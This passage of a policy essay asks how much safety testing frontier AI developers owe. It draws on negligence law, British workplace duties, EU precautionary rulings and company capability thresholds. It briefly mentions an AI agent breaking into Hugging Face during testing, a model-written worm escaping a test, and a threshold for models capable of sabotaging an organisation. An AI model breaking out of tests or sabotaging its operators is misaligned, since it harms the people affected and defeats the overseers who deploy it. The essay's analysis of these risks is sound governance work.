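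The court reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was "entitled to the same protection" as patients over 40, even if that number might seem very small. It noted that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and required no judgment. If doctors found the disease early, they could arrest it before it caused irreversible loss of sight. Citing *The T.J. Hooper*, the judges held that the precaution was so imperative that the profession's custom did not excuse omitting it.

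The court's reasoning resembles the Hand formula, with a small *P*, a large *L* and a tiny *B*, but the court never did the calculation. It compared the price of one test with one woman's sight, although doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case. At a hypothetical $10 per test, finding that case would cost $250,000. If the test also wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients, 500 people would need further examination for each case found, adding $50,000 at $100 each. Saving someone's sight might well be worth $300,000, so the decision may have been right, but the judges had no way of knowing. Among patients over 40, the same $10 test would find a case for every $330 to $500 spent.

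The claim that one patient is "entitled" to a test is hard to reconcile with the cost-benefit reading, because it is an argument from equal rights and would apply equally to a disease that affected one person in 25 million. However, Mrs Helling was nearsighted and kept coming back with eye trouble, so her own chance of having glaucoma may have been well above one in 25,000.

Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, disputed the judges' account of the glaucoma test. He argued that it could scratch the cornea, that a high reading did not prove glaucoma, and that a normal reading did not rule it out. He also listed other simple, cheap and fairly safe tests, from blood counts to reflex checks, and warned that doctors might have to give all of them to every patient to avoid liability. This would be defensive medicine, meaning care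 given mainly to avoid lawsuits.

Peizer also pointed out that other courts had excused much larger risks, such as a 1% chance of a bad reaction to a tuberculosis drug. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because avoiding that risk would have meant giving up a useful drug, while avoiding Mrs Helling's would have taken a few minutes. His worry about the number of tests is more serious. If there are fifty cheap tests, each may look reasonable on its own when a court considers a patient with the disease it would have found. Because the court sees only that patient, it is likely to overlook the cost of the other 49 tests.

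One of the judges, Robert Utter, agreed with the result but was uneasy about blaming doctors who had done everything their profession asked of them. He thought the court was coming close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they have taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, a court would not need to decide whether the test was worthwhile. Doctors would pay for each case they missed and could decide for themselves whether testing everyone would be cheaper.

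The state legislature tried to undo the decision the next year. According to a House committee report, the bill as introduced would restore the law as it stood before *Helling*. That bill referred to the care "practiced" by other doctors, but the 1975 statute required a patient to prove that the doctor had failed to use the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". The change from "practiced" to "possessed" allowed the decision to survive. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court majority reasoned that eye doctors possessed the skill to give simple tests even if they did not usually give them. Two judges dissented, calling this "absolutely contrary" to what the legislature had ordered. A later statute required the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider, and according to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*, the court read those words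 as adopting *Helling*.

*Gates* is easier to defend than *Helling*. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely nearsighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma, and her first eye pressure readings were borderline. Her doctor could have widened her pupils to see the optic nerves properly, or checked her field of vision. Both tests were cheap and harmless, but he did neither. By the time the clinic found glaucoma two years later, she was nearly blind. The borderline readings had raised the estimated probability of disease, which made a second test much more valuable. The tiered testing that Mougan and colleagues recommend for AI models follows the same logic.

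Courts elsewhere have also moved away from letting doctors set their own standard. *Regarded as Competent* reports that a new Restatement, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats medical custom only as evidence of reasonable care. The standard is still disputed, and *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* argues against two lawyers who want juries to have the last word, as they do in other negligence cases. The medical question is also open. In *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022), the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening, found too little evidence to say whether testing people without symptoms for glaucoma does more good than harm, even for those over 40. In 1974 the court had considered the test clearly worthwhile for patients whose risk was hundreds of times lower.

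### What a test is worth

A post on medical screening in the Becker-Posner Archive (2011), the preserved blog of the economist Gary Becker and the judge Richard Posner, lists the parts of the cost-benefit calculation missing from *Helling*. The benefit is the gain from early treatment, adjusted for the probability of finding a serious problem. The costs include the test itself, people's time, side effects and the fear that false alarms cause.

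For an AI model, suppose that the developer will release it without extra safeguards unless a test raises an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *d* the probability that the test detects a dangerous model, and *f* the probability that it raises a false alarm about a safe one. *A* is the loss that the developer averts by acting on a correct alarm, after paying for the safeguards. *F* is the cost of a false alarm, and *C* is the cost of the test, including delay. There are four possible outcomes:

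| Model | Result | Probability | Effect compared with not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Alarm | *p* × *d* | Saves *A* |
| Dangerous | No alarm | *p* × (1 − *d*) | None |
| Safe | Alarm | (1 − *p*) × *f* | Costs *F* |
| Safe | No alarm | (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) | None |

Multiplying each effect by its probability, adding them up and subtracting the cost of the test gives its value:

*V* = (*p* × *d* × *A*) − ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*) − *C*

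The developer should run the test if *V* is above zero. This rule is the Hand formula with the test as the precaution. The first term is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the other two make up the burden of testing.

In the earlier example, a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster unless the developer buys safeguards for $50 million. A perfect test is worth up to $9.95 million. If the test detects only 60% of dangerous models, its value falls to $5.97 million. If it also raises false alarms about 5% of safe models, and the developer buys unnecessary safeguards each time, its value falls by another $2.5 million. The developer should then pay no more than about $3.5 million for the test. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, the test would not be worth running even if it were free.

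False alarms matter this much because nearly all models in the example are safe. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test would raise about 80 false alarms for every real one. A test's ability to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones therefore matters more when the danger is rarer.

A clean result also makes the next test less valuable. In the example, it cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,400. A second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would be worth about $16,000 before subtracting its cost, compared with $3.5 million for the first. This is the practical reason to apply the Hand formula to each test separately.

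The calculation changes if the developer would buy the safeguards anyway. With a one in 100 chance of disaster, the expected loss is $100 million, so spending $50 million on safeguards makes sense even without a test. A test can then save money by showing that a model doesn't need them, but a missed danger becomes very expensive, because the developer will skip safeguards it would otherwise have bought. The test that detects 60% of dangerous models would still be worth about $7 million. If it detected only 50%, relying on it would be expected to cost more than it saved.

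None of these calculations is more reliable than its estimate of *p*, which for the worst dangers is little more than a guess. *A* may be hard to estimate as well, since some losses have no known upper limit. Even so, the formula can show which assumptions a decision depends on. If a test would be worth running at every probability that experts consider plausible, they can agree to run it without agreeing on the probability.

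### Gross disproportion in British workplace law

A company that openly does this calculation risks punitive damages in an American court. Jacobson and Kanna report that juries have awarded them against carmakers that weighed costs against safety, and they cite a verdict against General Motors over the placement of a fuel tank. Versions of the Hand formula dominate American negligence law, but judges normally tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done, without giving them the formula.

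Under British workplace law, by contrast, employers must make the comparison, and it is weighted towards safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before the accident and prove the disproportion in court. The Coal Board lost the case because it had not done so.

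The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers' general duties, including their duty not to endanger the public. Under section 6, designers and manufacturers of equipment for use at work must carry out "such testing and examination as may be necessary" to meet their duty to make it safe. The European Commission argued that the phrase required less of British employers than EU law did, but in 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed its case.

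In terms of the Hand formula, an employer may refuse a precaution only if

*B* > *k* × *P* × *L*

where *k* is a "disproportion factor" greater than one. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has not fixed a value for *k*. Its guidance refers to evidence that it gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The figures were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

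Suppose the test in the earlier example, which detects 60% of dangerous models, costs $10 million. Adding $2.5 million for false alarms brings its total burden to $12.5 million, about 2.1 times the $5.97 million of harm it prevents. The developer could refuse the test under the plain Hand formula and, by a small margin, with a factor of 2. With a factor of 3 or 10, the developer would have to run it.

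Critics can call these numbers arbitrary, because nobody has derived 2, 3 or 10 from a legal principle or from evidence about how people value safety. Economists can also object that a large factor defeats the purpose of weighing costs. With a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £10 million to prevent £1 million worth of harm, when spending the same money on another danger might prevent £10 million worth.

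Defenders can reply that the company usually does the calculation, has an interest in the result, and may leave out harms that are hard to price, so a factor above one allows for that bias. This is a good argument for some weighting, and perhaps for a heavier one where estimates are poor, but it does not support any particular number.

The Sizewell factors also suit tail risks badly, because they rise with the danger to each individual. The earlier example was an activity with a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people. If the possible victims are the EU's 450 million inhabitants, each faces about a one in 450 million chance of being killed each year. That is a low risk to the public, so the activity gets the lowest factor despite the number of people it could kill. British regulators do give extra attention to accidents that could kill many people at once, and they limit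 how much risk is tolerable at all, but neither is part of these factors.

Even a factor of 10 is small compared with the disagreement about probabilities. The two estimates for the $2 million test differed by a factor of 100. On the lower estimate, the test cost forty times its benefit, so a developer who believed that estimate could still refuse to run it.

### Negligence law and AI developers

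Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American negligence law already covers AI developers. Anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger other people or their property owes those people reasonable care. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company would plausibly be liable if the criminal could not have done this without the system, or if proper safeguards would have prevented it.

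In another of their examples, a worm that a model wrote during a test escapes and spreads. OpenAI came close to this when its agent broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the EU AI Act, negligence law has no exemption for research and testing, but a claimant would need a type of loss that courts compensate. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, although they have made exceptions in data breach cases.

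A company is usually not liable for criminal misuse of its products that it could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies to have trouble with this defence, because many have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. They add that courts can be flexible about what counts as foreseeable, and that some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that anyone could have predicted.

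The lawyers disagree more about industry custom. Choi writes that under the ordinary rule, a developer cannot defend itself by following industry standards if the whole industry lags behind, but it also would not have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Choi suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers, which is based on the customs of their profession, arguably fits AI better because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree about which are best.

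The choice could decide a case about testing. Suppose that every developer tested for dangerous biological abilities for only three days, and that a fourth day would have revealed a serious one. A developer would have a good defence if judged by custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it would have to explain why it could not spare another day. The ordinary rule seems better here. Peizer observed that profit often determines business customs, whereas courts had trusted doctors to put their patients first. AI companies race one another to release models, so in this respect they are more like tug owners than doctors.

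Choi's exception for cutting-edge research should also give the largest developers little protection, because some of them employ the people who invent the tests. If a court treated a company as knowing what its staff knew, as an English court would, the company could not plead ignorance of a danger that its researchers had described. Elicitation is a likely subject for such a claim. Researchers have known since at least 2024 how much a model's success rate can rise with better tools and instructions, and a court might view a developer that tested its model without them much like the owner of a tug without a radio.

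Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts judge how careful an AI system's makers were by examining the system itself, treating its "safety architecture" as a proxy for the standard of care. That could help a claimant who cannot see the developer's records, but it would be better evidence of safeguards than of testing, since a developer can test a model thoroughly and then ignore the results.

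No judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish how much testing reasonable care requires of a frontier developer. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot and that this led to his suicide. The AI policy organisation Fathom reports that the court allowed her negligence claim to proceed, based on the allegation that the developers knew of the dangers and released the chatbot anyway. In this preliminary ruling, the court did not decide whether the developers had been careless, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

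Settlements like this are one reason the law may stay unclear. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the great majority of viable claims settle, and that the rest can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Courts can also act only after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for the worst disasters. Fathom sympathises with a future juror who must decide whether a company chose its evaluations reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then the tests in dispute will probably be obsolete, and developers will learn little from the verdict about which tests they should be running.

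## The precautionary reading, from EU risk regulation

EU risk regulation lets public authorities restrict a product before anyone has shown that it does harm, whereas a court in a negligence case asks after an accident what the defendant should have done. The authorities' power comes from the precautionary principle, which the EU courts developed mainly in disputes over animal feed and pesticides.

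### Why missing evidence should count against release

The Hand formula needs a probability of harm, and a developer that has never looked for a danger doesn't have one. If the developer treats the missing figure as zero, the formula gives it no reason to run the tests that could supply the figure. On the precautionary reading, a serious suspicion of grave harm counts against release until the developer has investigated it.

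This argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible. Delaying a safe model for two months deprives the public of two months of its benefits, but the developer can still publish it later. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. But withdrawing the model would not remove a virus that someone had already built with its help.

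The developer is also best placed to produce the evidence, because it has full access to the model, employs people who understand it, and will earn the profits. If outsiders had to prove the danger, the developer would benefit from withholding information from them, and perhaps from not looking for the danger at all. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe enough gives it a reason to find out.

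These are good reasons to demand evidence, but they don't determine how much is enough. EU judges have had to decide that in particular cases.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. Bacteria that survive an antibiotic can become resistant to it and to related drugs. Scientists feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make some human medicines useless.

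Sweden had banned the practice in 1986, and when it joined the EU it could keep its ban until the end of 1998 while the EU decided what to do. On 17 December 1998 the Council withdrew authorisation for four antibiotics in feed, including virginiamycin and bacitracin zinc. Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, the only European manufacturer of bacitracin zinc, both sued.

The evidence against virginiamycin was substantial but incomplete. British public health scientists regarded a closely related drug, Synercid, as their best hope against some hospital infections that resisted other drugs. A World Health Organization meeting in 1997 had found enough evidence for concern. The Dutch Health Council supported ending the use of antibiotics as growth promoters, although it did not know how much they contributed to resistance in people. However, the Commission's own scientific committee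 on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk.

The case against bacitracin zinc was weaker. Nobody had scientifically established that resistance to it passed from animals to people. Even the Swedish report supporting the request for the ban described the available information as too scarce to assess the possible risks, and the scientific committee had given no opinion.

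The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld both bans on 11 September 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) and *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). It reasoned that the precautionary principle applies only where there is scientific uncertainty, so an authority can act without conclusive proof. But the authority may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk, which the court described as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it.

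The court also rejected zero risk as a standard. Nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm, so an authority that insisted on such proof could ban anything. The authority must instead decide what level of risk is unacceptable to society. The court treated this as a political choice, in which the authority may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. EU law requires a high level of health protection, but not the highest that is technically possible.

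Before it acts, the authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from experts who are independent and open about their methods. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, it may still act, at very short notice if necessary. It may depart from its experts' advice, as the Council did with virginiamycin, but it must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. It may act without the committee's opinion, as the Council did with bacitracin zinc, only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. The judges accepted that the Council had met these conditions.

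Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for research already under way, some of which the industry had helped to organise at considerable cost. The United States and Australia had decided to investigate further before considering a ban. The court replied that resistance was practically irreversible and spreading faster, and that fewer new antibiotics were reaching the market. The Council could therefore put human health ahead of finishing the research. The ban was provisional, and the Commission had to review it by the end of 2000.

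### Cost-benefit analysis in *Pfizer*

Pfizer also complained that the Council had not properly compared costs and benefits. The Council accepted that it had a duty to do so. In *Pfizer*, the court described cost-benefit analysis as a specific expression of the principle of proportionality in cases about managing risk, so a regulator that relies on precaution must still consider costs.

But the court required much less analysis than the Hand formula would, and it found enough in national reports that the Council had received. Sources before the court put the cost of Sweden's earlier ban at 74 million kronor for pig farmers and 12 million for poultry farmers, and Spanish livestock groups expected to lose about €30 million. Nobody compared these sums with an estimate of the infections prevented. The court gave public health much greater weight than economic interests, noted that farmers could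 produce meat without the antibiotics, and found no manifest error.

An authority can thus satisfy this kind of cost-benefit analysis without putting a figure on the probability of harm or the loss, but it must examine the main consequences on both sides and make a defensible choice. A developer objecting to a well-supported demand for a biological evaluation would therefore have a weak case if it argued that the authority had not shown the test to be worth its cost, and a stronger one if it argued that the authority had never considered the cost.

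### What regulators have to weigh

In its February 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*, the Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. The authority should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, review its measures as new data arrive, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Communication came out after the antibiotics ban, but in *Alpharma* the judges treated its account of risk assessment as a statement of the existing law.

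The Commission suggested that a cautious assessor could adopt the worst-case hypothesis at each step when data are inadequate, but warned that combining such hypotheses exaggerates the real risk. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong, each with a best estimate of one in ten and a pessimistic estimate of one in two. The best estimates multiply to one in 1,000 and the pessimistic ones to one in eight, which is 125 times higher. An evaluator who assumes the worst about a model's ability, the number of attackers and the model's safeguards could exaggerate the risk in the same way.

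The courts examined the duty to compare action with inaction in two pesticide cases. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of products containing three neonicotinoid insecticides destroyed honeybee colonies in several EU countries. In 2012, two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary doses of two of these insecticides could also weaken colonies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) thought the tested doses were probably higher than those bees usually encountered, and recommended more research. In January 2013, EFSA identified several high acute risks to bees and many gaps in the data. The Commission restricted the insecticides that May.

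Bayer and another manufacturer, Syngenta, challenged the restrictions, and the General Court rejected their claims in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Bayer and the Commission both thought filling the gaps would take at least one or two years, and the court held that the Commission did not have to wait. It also held that the Commission could have its own staff review a late 1,000-page study from Bayer instead of sending it to EFSA. The companies complained that there had been no impact assessment. An internal note to the responsible commissioner had summarised an industry study of the effects on farming, jobs and the environment, and the judges thought this was enough. They said an exact calculation would usually be impossible, because precaution applies when the important quantities are unknown. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021 (case C-499/18 P).

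The Commission lost the companion case, *BASF Agro*, the same day. The General Court (2018) annulled limits on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had imposed them without a prior impact assessment. New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* quotes the court's explanation that this failure itself "breached the precautionary principle".

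The practical difference between winning and losing was small, since a short note with an annex was enough to meet the duty. But the duty does prevent a regulator from taking precautions based only on the danger. If the AI Office ordered a three-month test, it would have to consider what users would lose during those months.

### Who must produce the evidence

Companies may not sell a pesticide in the EU without approval, and the applicant has to prove that the product meets the legal conditions. In *Bayer*, the General Court held that the burden shifts to the Commission after approval. To justify a later restriction, the Commission needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about safety, and it does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

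Leaving the tests to the applicant creates a conflict of interest, which the Court of Justice considered in *Blaise and Others* (C-616/17, 2019). Prosecutors had charged French activists who damaged containers of weedkiller containing glyphosate. The activists argued in their defence that the EU's approval system was too lax, partly because manufacturers supplied the safety studies. The French court asked the Court of Justice whether the pesticide regulation was compatible with the precautionary principle, which is the question *Fact or Fiction* examines.

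The Court of Justice upheld the regulation. It reasoned that an applicant who has to prove safety should provide the tests. But the authorities must examine those tests independently, take account of the most reliable data and the latest international research, and not automatically give the applicant's studies more weight than others. Cursory tests do not meet the applicant's burden of proof on whether a product causes cancer or other long-term harm.

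Frontier models fit this system only in part. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate them, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before release. Where prior approval isn't required, the Commission's 2000 Communication left authorities to decide case by case whether producers must prove safety. If the Commission's own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. This resembles the test for restricting an approved pesticide, except that the pesticide has already passed an official examination and the model may have passed only its developer's.

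The precautionary reading allows companies to do their own safety testing, but only if someone with the necessary skill and access can check the results. A regulator that only filed companies' reports would not meet the standard the Court set for weedkiller in *Blaise*.

### When to start testing, and when to stop

In Recital (g) of the Code of Practice, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. They also accept that they should consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading when they identify such risks. A developer should therefore look for some dangers before any model has shown them.

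That goes further than the antibiotics judgments, where scientists were worried about drugs already in use. An extrapolation can be evidence or conjecture, depending on what supports it. If three successive models had solved 10%, 30% and 60% of a set of virology tasks, a developer would have good reason to expect the next one to do better. A scientist would have nothing to check if someone merely argued that a future model might invent a weapon nobody has imagined.

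The pesticide cases suggest that starting an investigation requires less evidence than restricting a product. In *Bayer*, the court held that the Commission may begin a review when new research raises only a relatively small doubt, as long as the doubt is new and has a scientific basis. The Commission needs stronger evidence to withdraw or limit an approval. By analogy, a modest but well-founded suspicion should be enough to require a developer to test a model, though keeping the model off the market would require stronger evidence.

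A harm that has never happened can meet either standard. The Council banned bacitracin zinc in feed without being able to identify a patient who had died because of the practice. It had evidence that resistant bacteria were more common in chickens that had eaten the antibiotic, that resistance could plausibly pass to people, and that doctors might need the drug. For an engineered pandemic, the corresponding evidence would concern whether a model gives accurate help, whether novices can use that help, whether the model's safeguards fail, and whether anyone wants to cause a pandemic. Proof of one step does not establish the others, but a regulator would not have to wait for a pandemic before taking the combined evidence seriously.

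One reassuring result would not settle the matter either. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no benefit from AI on the core tasks, but it could easily have missed a substantial one, and it tested models from mid-2025. A regulator could reasonably still have doubts about a much stronger model, particularly if the developer's own tests showed that the model could help with known weapons.

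EU law also offers a standard of proof short of certainty. In a 2007 case about the weedkiller paraquat, which the court discussed in *Bayer*, the judges required authorities to establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that limits on a product's use would make it safe enough to approve. A developer could apply a similar standard to its safeguards and stop testing once no scientifically supported doubt remained that the risk was below the acceptable level, even if someone could still imagine a disaster.

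When no feasible test could remove the doubt, the regulators in these cases restricted the product and let research continue. A developer in that position could limit the model to trusted users, strengthen its safeguards or withhold it. The precautionary reading therefore doesn't require unlimited testing. It places the burden of doubts that testing cannot resolve on the developer and the people who wanted to use the model.

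### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known criticism of the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He had little objection to weak versions, which say only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. He objected to the strong version, under which a possible danger is reason enough to regulate. He argued that the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because regulation and inaction both create dangers.

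Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. They pay more attention to a vivid disaster than to a benefit that never arrives, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a possible gain. In the earlier hospital-software example, a two-month test leads to ten deaths. Officials will call the test cautious if they think only about a pandemic and reckless if they think only about the hospitals.

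Trade groups supporting the manufacturer raised a similar argument in *Pfizer*. They predicted that animals without antibiotics in their feed would fall ill more often, so farmers would use more antibiotics as medicine and increase resistance. The court considered this and looked at Sweden, where animals' health had suffered for about three years after its ban. Farmers had then improved hygiene, and total use of antibiotics had fallen. The judges acknowledged that countries with more intensive farming might do worse, but they found no manifest error.

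The simplest form of the objection therefore does not apply to the EU's principle, which requires scientific evidence of the danger and a comparison of action with inaction. The Commission lost *BASF Agro* because it had skipped the comparison. These requirements make the EU's principle closer to the weak version than to the one Sunstein attacked.

They don't solve the problem, though. The rule that health outweighs economic interests made *Pfizer* fairly easy to decide because the company's losses were mostly money. It doesn't settle cases with lives at stake on both sides, as in the hospital example. A regulator could still favour testing because a pandemic would be irreversible, or because the ten deaths are less certain than they look, but it would have to argue for that choice rather than just appeal to precaution.

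### Planning for the worst case

Sunstein accepted special treatment for some catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear*, and later in *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein considered the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker picks the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is a poor rule for most regulation, but a defensible one when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst outcome would be catastrophic and the cost of avoiding it is not extreme.

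Taken literally, maximin can be an argument against testing, even though it sounds like an argument for it. Suppose the hospital model might cause a million deaths, and a two-month test catches 99% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the developer withholds the model for ten years, 600 people die whom it would have saved, at five a month. If the developer releases the model after it passes the test, a million people could still die, because the test misses 1% of dangerous models. Maximin therefore favors withholding the model even if it passes, which makes the test pointless.

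| Choice | Deaths if the model is safe | Deaths if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Test, and release if the result is clean | 10 | 600 if the test finds the danger, 1,000,010 if it misses it |
| Withhold for ten years | 600 | 600 |

Maximin favours withholding the model and ranks testing last because, at worst, the test misses a danger after the delay has already caused ten deaths. A more accurate test would rank no higher unless it were perfect. Yet if the model had a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected deaths would be 1,000 from immediate release, 600 from withholding and about 21 from testing.

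The developer would not need a precise probability to favor testing, because testing has the lowest expected deaths at any probability between about one in 99,000 and one in 18. An expert who put the probability at one in ten million would prefer to release the model immediately, so maximin matters most when people can't agree on even a rough range.

A developer can make maximin more useful by limiting the harm if a test misses a danger. For example, it could release the model to a few hospitals under close supervision, so that a missed danger could not spread as far. The worst result of testing would then be less severe, and maximin might favour testing.

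The choice also depends on how much people value the gains they would give up. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin makes sense when people lack reliable probabilities, find some outcomes unacceptable and care relatively little about gains above the safe minimum. The last condition is hard to meet for a model that might cure diseases. Sunstein raises the related worry that a regulator who considers only the worst cases gives no weight to "miracles", very large benefits whose probability is as uncertain as that of the disasters.

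Some analysts would keep cost-benefit analysis and give disasters extra weight within it. The Regulatory Review's *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Precautionary Principle* argues that the method can account for society's aversion to risk. This seems better when there is at least a rough range of probabilities, because others can see the extra weight and dispute it. The British disproportion factor works much the same way.

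### Do the EU courts apply the principle consistently?

Critics also charge that the courts use the principle inconsistently, so nobody can predict how much evidence will be enough. The rulings give this charge some support. The Council won the virginiamycin case even though it had acted against the advice of the Commission's own committee, and it won the bacitracin zinc case with no advice from the committee at all. Eleven weeks later, in *Artegodan* (2002), the same court annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several slimming drugs. In the paraquat case, it annulled an approval because the Commission had been too lenient.

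Farm groups supporting Pfizer made a similar complaint when they asked why the EU treated antibiotics in feed more strictly than tobacco. The court answered that they had not shown the two risks to be comparable. *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis* (2017) discusses a collection of studies that compared precaution in Europe and the United States and found mixed results. The paper considers the collection's evidence of diversity convincing.

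Some of the inconsistency disappears on a closer look. In *Artegodan*, the Commission lacked the power to withdraw the drugs, and experts had changed their judgment of the drugs' benefits without new evidence. In *BASF Agro*, the Commission had not compared the consequences. In the paraquat case, the approval had not adequately addressed solid evidence of danger. In each case the judges could identify a definite fault in how the Commission had acted without estimating the risk themselves. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes precaution as an inner limit on the institutions' broad discretion, which fits the Commission's record of losing both for being too lenient and for being too strict.

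The critics are still right that the substantive standard is vague. The judges have never explained how much data it takes to show "adequately" that a risk exists, and the bacitracin zinc case suggests it can be very little. A developer could predict fairly well which procedural mistakes would lead a court to annul an order from the AI Office, but not how strong the evidence of danger would have to be.

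Lawmakers can reduce this vagueness by fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance. For bees, the pesticide regulation requires either negligible exposure or no unacceptable effect on the survival and development of colonies. That standard is open to interpretation, but it gives testers something to measure. The AI Act has no equivalent for pandemics or cyberattacks, and signatories to the Code of Practice are asked to define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. In *Alpharma*, the judges reserved that choice for public institutions, whereas companies currently make it first for frontier models.

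## The capability-threshold reading, from company frameworks and AI statutes

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must test a model more thoroughly or strengthen its protections. Anthropic built its first safety policy around such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice and new laws in California and New York use the same idea.

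### Why measure ability instead of probability

Four things have to happen before a criminal can cause a catastrophe with a model's help. The model must have the necessary ability, someone must try to use it, the safeguards must fail, and the attack must work. If each probability takes the earlier steps as given, then

*P*(harm) = *P*(ability) × *P*(attempt) × *P*(safeguards fail) × *P*(attack works)

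Nobody has good estimates of the last three factors for a disaster that has never happened. But no probability is greater than one, so the product can't exceed *P*(ability). If testers are 99.9% sure that a model lacks the ability, the risk by this route is at most one in 1,000, however many people want to misuse the model. That would still be too high for a pandemic, but the other three factors reduce it further. Experts whose estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic differ by a factor of 100 can therefore agree that a model that can't follow a laboratory protocol doesn't need a laboratory trial.

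Thresholds also save money. Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year, and two of them come close to a biological threshold. Running a $2 million trial on every model would cost $20 million, while running it on only those two would cost $4 million. A company can also set a threshold years before it has a finished product and a launch date, when it has less reason to persuade itself that a convenient answer is right.

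The inequality is much less useful once a model has the ability, because *P*(ability) is then close to one and so is the upper limit on the risk. The risk again depends on the three factors that nobody can estimate well. A threshold can therefore justify stopping the tests on a weak model, but it can't show how dangerous a strong one is.

### How three companies use thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

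- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a known chemical or biological weapon.
- The model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19.
- An organisation relies on the model so heavily, and gives it so much access, that the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier.
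- The model can automate the work of large research teams, or dramatically speed it up. For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

There is no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company restricts what its public models will do in that field.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The company's policy does not prescribe particular tests, so staff must argue from whatever evidence they have. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the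 board.

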